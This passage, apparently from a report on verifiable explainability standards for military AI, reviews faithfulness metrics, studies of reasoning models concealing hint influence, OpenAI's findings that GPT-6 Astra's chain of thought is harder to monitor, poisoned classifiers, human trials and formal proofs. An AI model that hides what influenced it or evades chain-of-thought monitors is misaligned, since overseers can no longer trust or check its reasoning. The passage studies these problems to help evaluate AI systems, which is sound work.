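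The table gives the results for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with several possible answers. The researchers used 310 of them.

| Model | Cases of disagreement | Only the first metric says "faithful" | Only the second metric says "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 158 (51.0%) | 95 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 168 (54.2%) | 131 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 162 (52.3%) | 117 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 111 (35.8%) | 74 | 37 |

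The average disagreement between the metrics is 48.3% on ECQA and 50.4% over all six datasets, about the same as if one metric's results were replaced by coin tosses.

The 48% disagreement is surprising because the second metric is close to one of the three parts of the first. The cut-off probably explains some of it. About a quarter of the explanations, or 78 of 310, should pass a 75th-percentile threshold, but for Llama 3.3 70B at least 131 passed the first metric. Many explanations presumably tied at the threshold score and all passed. A different cut-off would change the rate of disagreement, so the 48% figure applies to these two metrics as the researchers set them up.

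In Dhaini and colleagues' results for a sarcasm dataset, the more lenient metric depended on the model. The second metric was more lenient in 83 of 99 disagreements for Llama 3.1 8B, but the first was more lenient in 83 of 88 for Mistral 7B. These figures contradict their statement that the direction of disagreement was consistent across models within each dataset. An evaluator therefore could not correct for the difference by treating one metric as generally stricter.

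More seriously, neither metric reliably tests whether an explanation is true. In the garrison example, the model could edit its false explanation about serviced vehicles to support the engineers. If it then chose the engineers after reading the new version, the second metric would rate the original, false explanation as faithful. This test shows that a written argument can sway the model, not that the argument produced the original answer. The first part of the first metric is weaker still because it checks only what the text can answer, like the question-based measure cited by the European Defence Agency's working group. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that neither metric directly reveals the model's hidden reasoning, and they advise against treating any single metric as the truth.

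To compare metrics, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counts how often a metric prefers the faithful one, which would be half the time by chance. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) creates unfaithful examples by keeping cases in which a hint at the correct answer made the model switch to it from a wrong one, but the reasoning does not refer to the hint. A buyer could use either kind of example to test metrics before writing one into a contract, though a metric that detects planted hints may still miss other influences.

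### How often reasoning models disclose an influence

The largest of these hint studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested twelve reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's suggested answer and information supposedly obtained by unethical means. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint (29%).

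The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Young reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The newer results vary widely, so low disclosure is not a fixed property of reasoning models. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

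Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. On average, models acknowledged hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in only 53.9% of cases, and hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%. Sycophancy hints are the closest to the note from the previous shift, so a supplier who quoted only an overall rate could hide poor performance on the influence most likely in an intelligence cell.

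Disclosure also depends on which text the user can see. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who sees only the final answer gets much less disclosure than a test of the chain of thought would suggest.

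These rates depend on who or what decides that a text acknowledges a hint. Young cites his own comparison of three automatic methods on the same 10,276 cases, in which the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a reasoning text says "the user thinks it is B, and B does fit", one judge might count this as an acknowledgement and another might treat it as a passing remark. A pass mark of 80% would mean little unless the requirement also specified the judge and the wording of its instructions.

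### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. Monitorability is how well someone can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. It is less demanding than faithfulness, since the chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still contain the fact the reader needs.

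OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured it. It gives Astra a task and then asks another model, called the monitor, a question about how Astra behaved. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI compares the monitor's verdict with a known or separately graded result, and scores it with a measure called g-mean², normally defined as:

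g-mean² = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, except in two sets of tasks. In those, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change, much like the serviced vehicles in the garrison example.

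By contrast, monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because in two sets of tasks Astra's answers mentioned the planted change more often. Monitors still did substantially better when they could read the reasoning. OpenAI also found that some differences between the models came from mistakes by the monitor or the grader, so small changes in the score may be poor evidence of a difference between models.

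OpenAI's wider concern about Astra rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But Astra's reasoning was also shorter in ordinary tests. An upgrade that improves a model's answers could therefore make them harder to check for a ministry that relies on written reasoning. The gap between the models was especially large at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. An evaluator would need to repeat the tests for each new version, at the setting that staff use.

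## Testing explanations on the people who use them

Tests of faithfulness and monitorability compare an explanation with the model it describes. A buyer cannot use them to find out whether the officer who reads the explanation makes better decisions, which on one view is the only result worth measuring.

An army wants explanations to help an operator decide whether to act on an AI system's output. A standard should therefore compare the decisions operators make with and without explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, liken an explanation to a signal, which achieves nothing unless the receiver understands it, and someone has to check that the receiver does. They add that no drug company would sell a drug without clinical trials, however good the results in simulations and mice.

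Measuring performance also works without a known correct explanation, because people often know the correct answer to the task. A security centre can look up which of last month's alerts were real intrusions and count its analysts' mistakes without first deciding what "faithful" means. The same count works for explanations shown as bar charts, heat maps or written paragraphs. It also reveals faults that no calculation on the model would, such as feature names that analysts don't recognise.

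### DARPA's four measures

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, applied much of this thinking in its Explainable AI programme. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), says the agency formulated the programme in 2015 to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The research ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, specifies that users should trust the systems "appropriately", so an explanation that only made people more confident would have missed the goal.

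*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an early briefing, lists questions users ask of an AI system, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The programme's evaluations used four main measures, which the table applies to the intrusion detector.

| Measure | What an evaluator would ask | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do analysts say the explanations are clear and useful? | Analysts may like a false explanation |
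| Mental model | Can analysts predict the detector's verdicts, or say when it will fail? | They may still sort alerts badly |
| Task performance | Do analysts sort alerts more accurately or faster? | The verdict may have helped them, rather than the explanation |
| Appropriate trust | Do analysts accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones? | The test may contain too few wrong verdicts |

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by the psychologists Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, provides scales for the first of these. It separates the "goodness" of an explanation from the user's satisfaction with it. Researchers judge goodness by checking the explanation itself against a checklist, and they should not be the people who built the system. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system, by rating how far they agree with statements about whether the explanation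 is understandable, satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete, useful, accurate and trustworthy.

The usual check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people answer its k items consistently:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha approaches 1 when people who give one item a high rating tend to give the others high ratings too. It cannot show that the ratings reflect understanding, and Hoffman and his colleagues treat the validity of their scale as a separate question. Operators of the bomb-disposal robot that wrongly reported "Obstacle ahead" could not see that the battery was overheating, so they might have rated the message clear, sufficient and accurate. Their ratings would have been consistent even though the message was wrong.

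Mental models take more work to test because the questions have to be written to fit the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes direct tests of knowledge and one study in which participants gave reasons why an AI system might fail. It also warns that an explanation should raise trust only where more trust is justified. If a detector is poor at spotting botnets, a good explanation should make analysts trust it less on botnets.

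### What the programme found

DARPA's research teams tested their methods on about 12,700 people. In slides from July 2021, Turek, who led the programme in its later years and co-wrote the retrospective, reports that people prefer AI systems that explain their decisions. But he reports that explanations improve people's work only when the task is hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse. Explanations are most helpful when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The results can also change over time, so a test on an analyst's first day may not predict how she will work six months later.

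These warnings are useful for anyone designing a test, but the slides give no effect sizes for them. About 10,800 of the participants, or 85%, did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Findings about online participants may not hold for trained operators who have seconds to decide.

In one of the programme's projects, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has hidden a trigger that makes the model give wrong answers. A person using the tool outperformed the automated detectors available in September 2020. This is encouraging for security work, but measuring how much the tool contributed would also require testing people who looked for the triggers without it.

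The other project, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, used an AI to diagnose collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. It explained the diagnoses by showing radiologists similar images. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition itself. They therefore did well on a test of their mental model of the AI, which helps users know when to overrule it, but the diagnosis matters more to the patient.

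### How much explanations add to advice

Many studies credit explanations with gains that may come from the AI's advice. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs a group that sees the advice without the explanation.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options. In one analysis, of 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help. In the other, of 7,706 participants, people who received advice with explanations did only slightly better than people who received advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average gain may be an overestimate.

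Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (statements of what would have to change for the output to change). Individual experiments sometimes do find a difference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested six kinds of explanation and a no-explanation baseline on 286 people. It reported benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores. A buyer could reasonably try counterfactuals first, but the evidence doesn't justify a standard that requires one type.

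### Satisfied users who perform no better

Buçinca and colleagues tested the less expensive measures in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Participants judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they did on this task. Neither did results on an artificial task in which people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. A supplier could therefore report that users like its explanations and can predict the system's answers from them, even if the explanations do not improve anyone's decisions.

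Shymanski and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite the same conclusion that evaluators of human-AI teams should measure the team's performance. They measure satisfaction and comprehension instead, because team performance is not a goal of their explanations. This exception is fair, since an explanation for a member of the public stopped by a border-control system, for example, may have no task attached to it.

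Experts can misjudge their own understanding as much as anyone else. Engineers often assume that people can read formal specifications, which state in logical notation what a system must and must not do, and check whether the system will behave well. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, tested this assumption on 62 people, some of them familiar with such notation. The participants judged whether each specification would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag.

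Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would average 50%. They leaned towards approval, so they did worst on the faulty specifications, which a safety check is meant to catch. People who already knew the notation were especially prone to overconfidence. If the laboratory had asked only whether the specifications were clear, it might have concluded that they worked.

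### Explanations that make people accept wrong advice

A convincing explanation can also do harm. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues argue that it can combine with automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. A doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what she already believes, even though the model reached its answer in some other way. They do not test this experimentally, but an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), supports it. Participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations did not improve the joint results, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

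Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems to conflict with this, but both could be true. An analyst has grounds to object when an explanation exposes a bad reason, such as a malware detector's reliance on paper size, but loses them when the explanation sounds sensible whatever the verdict.

Harmful explanations can raise overall performance, which is a problem for a standard. In a hypothetical test, analysts judge 200 alerts using a detector that classifies 180 correctly, and a supplier adds persuasive but false explanations.

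| | Verdict alone | Verdict with false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 180 | 153 | 171 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 165 | 175 |

Accuracy rises from 82.5% to 87.5%, but the analysts also accept twice as many wrong verdicts, 16 instead of 8. The detector alone would have been right 180 times out of 200, so a standard based on total accuracy would give its best mark to explanations that made analysts agree with everything, even though those analysts would catch none of the detector's errors.

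This is a serious objection to using a single performance score, though the evaluator can answer much of it by reporting the two kinds of verdict separately. It also shows that performance cannot replace faithfulness. An operator may do well with a false explanation, but the same explanation will mislead an investigator who later relies on it to find out why the system failed.

### How rarely researchers test on people

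Suh and her colleagues, who also work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried to count how many papers on explainable AI include a test with people. The US Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering supported the work under an Air Force contract, and the paper states that its conclusions are not necessarily the department's.

A search of the research database Scopus, refined over three months with a professional librarian, returned 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. It included preprints but excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Of these 18,254 papers, 253 also used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253. A paper counted as validated if it described any experiment in which people tested the proposed method. Comparing explanations with existing human-written labels did not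 count, nor did claiming that the method was explainable by design.

Sixteen papers were off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had tested their method on people. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

That figure is probably much too low. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. They say that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested explanations on real users. On either estimate, most new methods are published without evidence that they help anyone.

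The tests that do exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, and many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security specialists the system was meant for. Many evaluations only asked whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. A standard that required only "testing with users" would accept all of these.

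### Whether computed scores predict people's judgements

If a program could predict how people would judge an explanation, buyers could avoid most of this testing. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues built such a program (*Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, 2025). It scores each explanation, and if the score is too low, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction it explains, and passes the case to a person.

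The real opinions used for training came from 175 people who play and watch football. Each person saw 30 shots at goal, each with a model's estimate of the chance of scoring and a SHAP explanation based on features such as the distance to the goal. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how closely each explanation matched the one they would have given. Five people rated each of the 1,050 explanations.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. Their program reached 0.63, and PASTA, an earlier metric that also learns from human ratings, reached 0.51. Both had trained on the same group's opinions, so a buyer could expect either to be a poor substitute for asking people.

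Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about some explanations, which leaves no agreed rating for a metric to predict. The researchers discarded nearly a third of the explanations because their ratings varied too widely, leaving 718 of the 1,050.

The researchers compared faithfulness scores with a stand-in for expert opinion, a second model's explanations, on eight other datasets, but did not compare them with the football ratings. The AUROC for faithfulness ranged from 0.86 on a dataset about customers who leave a company to 0.42, worse than guessing, on one about credit cards. The result is only suggestive because no people gave those opinions, though the researchers cite other work that found a similar mismatch with human judgement.

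We should expect a mismatch because the football question measures plausibility. If a malware detector relies on paper size, an analyst will give the true explanation a low rating. A filter trained on her ratings would withhold that explanation but pass a false one that named a suspicious script. Sending the case with the withheld explanation to a person is sensible, but nobody will discover the flaw unless someone also reviews the withheld explanations.

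### A test that a buyer could run

The table sets out a test for the intrusion detector, using the five parts of a verifiable standard. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Property | Explanations help analysts reject the detector's mistakes without making them reject its correct verdicts |
| Measure | Share of wrong verdicts rejected and share of correct verdicts accepted, reported separately, with the time per alert |
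| Test procedure | The evaluator assigns 46 analysts at random to two equal groups. Each analyst judges the same 30 past alerts, 10 of which the detector got wrong. One group sees the verdicts and the other sees the verdicts with explanations |
| Pass mark | The group with explanations rejects significantly more wrong verdicts, accepts at most five percentage points fewer correct ones, and stays within the centre's normal time per alert |
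| Evidence | Alerts, known outcomes, screens, every analyst's answers and the analysis plan, fixed before the test |

A third of the verdicts in the test are wrong, far more than in normal work, because a realistic share would leave too few to measure. The evaluator should not tell analysts the proportion, and should choose the alerts herself so that the supplier cannot pick ones that favour its product. Analysts should also record their own answer before they see the verdict, so that the evaluator can tell whether they changed their minds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines which factors lead people to do so after an AI's suggestion.

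The number of analysts comes from a standard formula for the judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong verdicts that the two groups reject. With these constants, a useless explanation has a 5% chance of producing a significant improvement and a useful one has an 80% chance. If explanations raise the share from 60% to 75%, n is 118. Ten answers from one analyst carry less information than ten answers from different people. If each analyst gives ten answers, a modest correlation of 0.1 between an analyst's answers multiplies the requirement by 1.9, to about 224 judgements, or 23 analysts, in each group.

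The study would benefit from a third group of 23 analysts who see placebo explanations, taken from other alerts with the same verdict. If they did as well as the group with real explanations, the content of the explanations would be adding nothing.

The two-group version of the test takes 46 hours of analysts' time at two minutes per alert, plus the work of preparing the alerts. Critics call such tests slow and expensive, but this seems modest for a system that a centre may use for years. Detecting small effects is a bigger problem. The evaluator would need about 220 analysts in each group to detect a rise from 60% to 65%, which is more than most centres employ. Haag found that explanations usually add little to advice, so many suppliers would fail this test even though their explanations help slightly. A buyer might accept that, reasoning that a benefit too small to detect is not worth a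 contract requirement.

People with security clearances are also hard to assemble, especially a second time. An analyst who has seen the alerts cannot take the same test again, so the evaluator needs a reserve of unused alerts. The evaluator could run the main test on declassified or artificial traffic with uncleared analysts of similar experience, then have a few cleared analysts check whether the results differ on the real system. Students would be cheaper, but using them would bring back the weakness that Suh and her colleagues criticise. In response to complaints about biased and unrepresentative participants, they point out that the standard datasets for measuring AI accuracy have the same faults and are still widely used.

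Each result applies to only one task, however the study is designed, so the buyer has to choose the tasks where a mistake would matter most. Computed tests can reduce the amount of testing that needs analysts. The evaluator would run them first, to reject unfaithful explanations before any analyst spends time on them, and again after every update to the model. She would bring the analysts back when the screen, the type of explanation or the detector's pattern of mistakes has changed.

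## Explanations that can be proved correct

Deletion tests and tests with analysts rely on samples, so a good result covers only the cases the evaluator tried. For some models, a program can prove that an explanation holds for every case in a stated range. Researchers call this formal explainability. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) dates the field to 2018 and 2019.

### Sufficient reasons

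A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes a model's output whatever values the other features take. For a model f, an input x and a set of features S:

S is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that matches x on S

A sufficient reason is therefore a rationale with a guarantee, because its definition covers every such z, whereas the sufficiency metric tries only one. The full list of features always meets this definition, so researchers look for a minimal sufficient reason, which stops being sufficient if any one feature is dropped.

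Suppose an alarm sounds when at least two of three signals are on, and the input is (1,1,0). The first two signals are a sufficient reason for the alarm, because it sounds whether the third is on or off. The first signal alone is not sufficient, because the alarm would stay silent for (1,0,0).

If the input is (1,1,1), any two of the signals are enough to guarantee the output, so there are three minimal reasons. All three can be proved correct, so correctness alone can't determine which one to show. An operator might want the pair of sensors she can inspect fastest, while an investigator might want all three pairs. If the choice is left to the supplier, it could show whichever pair sounds most reassuring.

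Minimal reasons can also differ in length. Another alarm might sound when signal A is on, or when signals B and C are both on. If all three are on, A alone is one minimal reason, and B and C together are another. A contract that requires a minimal reason would therefore not guarantee the shortest one.

### How solvers avoid checking every case

The obvious way to check a reason is to try every combination of the other features. If there are n of them, each either on or off, this takes up to 2ⁿ checks, or about a billion for 30 features. If the features are pixels that can take any brightness, the number of combinations is infinite.

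The toy intrusion detector adds up its features, so checking a proposed reason for an alarm takes only one sum. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.6, and someone proposes failed logins (0.5) and the unusual port (0.3) as the reason. Together they add up to 0.8, and no hour can bring the score below that, so the reason is sufficient. One sum would also be enough for a detector that added up 30 features.

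Programs called solvers or verifiers do something similar for neural networks. They calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy network with three inputs, where two are fixed and the third can be anything from 0 to 1. The predicted class then scores between 46 and 55, and the other class between 15 and 22. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of the free input can change the prediction.

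If the ranges do overlap, the solver splits the problem into cases. A common type of neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the solver can get tighter ranges by treating these two cases separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks are hard to verify. In practice, users set a time limit, and the solver may return "unknown".

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds a minimal reason by freeing the features one at a time. If the solver proves that the prediction cannot change, the feature stays free. If the solver finds an input that changes the prediction, the feature goes into the reason, and that input shows how it matters. If the solver runs out of time, the feature also goes into the reason, which is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary. In the paper's nine-feature example, nine queries leave features 4, 5 and 8 in the reason.

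The order of the queries affects the size of the reason. For images of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues got reasons averaging 181 pixels when they freed the least influential pixels first, and 294 when they used a random order.

### How large a model can be

Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues did much of the early work on explanations that can be proved correct. According to Wu and colleagues, early results for neural networks covered models with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished between two handwritten digits. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) still names scale as the field's best-known limitation.

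The largest network in the table, from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), has 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 neurons. The third column gives the maximum change allowed for each free pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Study | Model | Permitted change | Average pixels in the reason | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
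| Wu and colleagues | Digit classifier | 5% | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifier | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 14 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons | 10% | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Largest network, digits | 25% | 452 of 784 | 4 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | Largest network, photographs | 6% | 731 of 1,024 | 7 hours |

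The results for the largest network are averages over only three images, and its developers had trained it to be easier to verify. The 731 pixels also explain very little. They cover 71% of the picture, and the solver had only failed to prove them irrelevant, without showing that any of them mattered.

De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a looser definition, in which unresolved pixels remain free during later queries. This makes it easier for the solver to find inputs that change the prediction. The time fell to 1.8 hours, and on average the solver found such an input for 467 of the 733 pixels in a reason. The reasons were no shorter, but a reader could separate the pixels known to matter from the doubtful ones.

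Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and they restore detail only where the proof fails. This cut the average time to explain a digit from 208 to 122 seconds. For traffic signs it fell from 6.5 to 2.8 hours, which is still far too slow for an operator but might be acceptable to an accident investigator.

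It may be easier to prove explanations correct for intrusion detectors than for image classifiers, because intrusion detectors often use tens of features instead of hundreds of pixels. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each taking only a few features as input. They prove that even limited interaction between features can make the shortest reason as hard to find as in an ordinary neural network. In the worst case, the number of solver queries grows exponentially.

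The task becomes manageable again if the features fall into small groups that do not interact. Refaeli and colleagues found shorter reasons than the one-at-a-time search did on nine tabular datasets of this kind. For German credit applications, the average reason included 31% of the features instead of 66%, and took under 4 minutes to find instead of 51. A buyer who wants provable explanations might therefore do better to specify a suitable type of model than to wait for faster solvers.

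None of these methods is close to working for the language models that armed forces now use, which have billions of parameters. De Palma and colleagues note that even switching from images to text may require substantial changes to the technique.

### A guarantee only for the stated inputs

The guarantee covers only input changes within a chosen range. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a handwritten zero, no combination of 1% changes to the pixels alters the prediction, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. Allowing larger changes requires longer reasons. A supplier could therefore get short explanations by choosing a small range, and the proofs would all still be valid.

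Small ranges also don't reflect what an adversary can do. The traffic-sign proofs allow each free pixel to change by 0.5%, but someone who paints on the sign can change it far more. If the range instead covers every possible input, the reason may become longer to rule out combinations that could never occur.

Wu and colleagues also tested a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing. The reasons usually included the centreline, which is reassuring. The proof allowed the other pixels to change by 5%, but held the pixels in the reason at their exact values. It therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that modest changes in brightness, for example from the weather, would not compromise taxiing, because a cloud would darken all the pixels.

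The solver can also be wrong. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that solvers often have numerical tolerances and time limits, and *Logic-Based Explainability* calls on researchers to certify the computed explanations too. An evaluator could rerun important proofs with a second solver.

### What the proofs show about popular methods

Researchers can use solvers to check explanations from other methods. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and SIS, which sample altered inputs to find features that are nearly sufficient. On each of three image datasets, at most 25% of either method's explanations were sufficient, and for photographs of everyday objects the figures were 3% and 0%. Anchors is meant to find only nearly sufficient features, so this test holds it to a stricter standard than its designers intended.

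Wu and colleagues had already shown that explanations produced by Anchors can be wrong. In one case, Anchors highlighted part of a picture as the reason a network recognised a "keep right" sign. When they kept that part and replaced the background, the network classified the sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Of 100 such explanations for traffic signs, 72 held when tested with ten replacement backgrounds, but only 15 held with 1,000. A supplier who tested with ten backgrounds would therefore have reported a much better result than one who tested with 1,000.

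Attribution scores can mislead in a different way. Suppose a triage tool gives security alerts a priority from 1 to 5. Every alert from a test network gets a 2. Any other alert gets a 1 if the targeted computer has the relevant security update and a 5 if it does not. An alert about an updated computer on a test network gets a 2, and the only minimal sufficient reason is that the alert came from a test network.

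SHAP gives a different answer. If all four combinations are equally common, the expected priority changes as SHAP reveals the features:

| Features revealed | Expected priority |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Test network | 2.0 |
| Security update | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.0 |

The test network lowers the priority by 0.5 if revealed first and raises it by 0.5 if revealed second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is zero. The update lowers the priority by 1 if revealed first and has no effect if revealed second, so its value is −0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole change to the update, which made no difference to this alert, and none to the test network, which determined the priority.

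SHAP's arithmetic correctly explains why the priority differs from the average, but an analyst could easily misread a value of zero as "irrelevant". *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks, but a proof that the value is zero would not correct this mistake.

An earlier survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), cites an informal explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. A sufficient reason cannot fit both, at least within its stated range, because every application it fits there must receive the same decision.

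### Proofs about a secret model

A solver needs the model's parameters, which the owner of a classified or proprietary system may refuse to share. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, partly solve this problem by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a citizen proves that her income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without disclosing the income.

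*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LIME. The work received funding from US defence research bodies, including DARPA, but its main example is a bank that refuses a loan. The bank could make decisions with one model and explain them with a less objectionable one, or tune LIME's settings until the explanation looked harmless.

Their protocol has three steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's parameters but fits only those parameters. The owner can no longer swap models without detection.
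2. For each query, the owner and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two together determine which altered inputs LIME uses. Neither side can pick favourable ones.
3. The owner returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that the committed model and the declared version of LIME produced both.

For standard LIME on neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 neurons and at most 23 input features.

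The protocol suits secret systems because users can check explanations without seeing the model's parameters. An army could buy an intrusion detector from an ally that will not reveal the parameters, and still confirm that every explanation came from the model the army had tested, provided the ally published the commitment before the tests. However, the protocol assumes that the model's architecture is public, which some agencies would not accept.

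The proof also establishes much less than a sufficient reason does. It shows that the owner ran LIME correctly, so it is valid even if LIME's explanation is unfaithful to the model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. They say that preventing this requires a proof of how the owner trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) pursues such proofs for XGBoost. *Certified but Private* (2026) concerns zero-knowledge proofs of guarantees about neural networks. Such proofs might eventually let an outsider check a sufficient reason without seeing the model.

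An explanation that has been proved correct can still leak information. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Shokri, Strobel and Zick that publishing feature-based explanations alongside predictions makes it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. An enemy could use this to learn which of its malware samples an intelligence agency has already captured.
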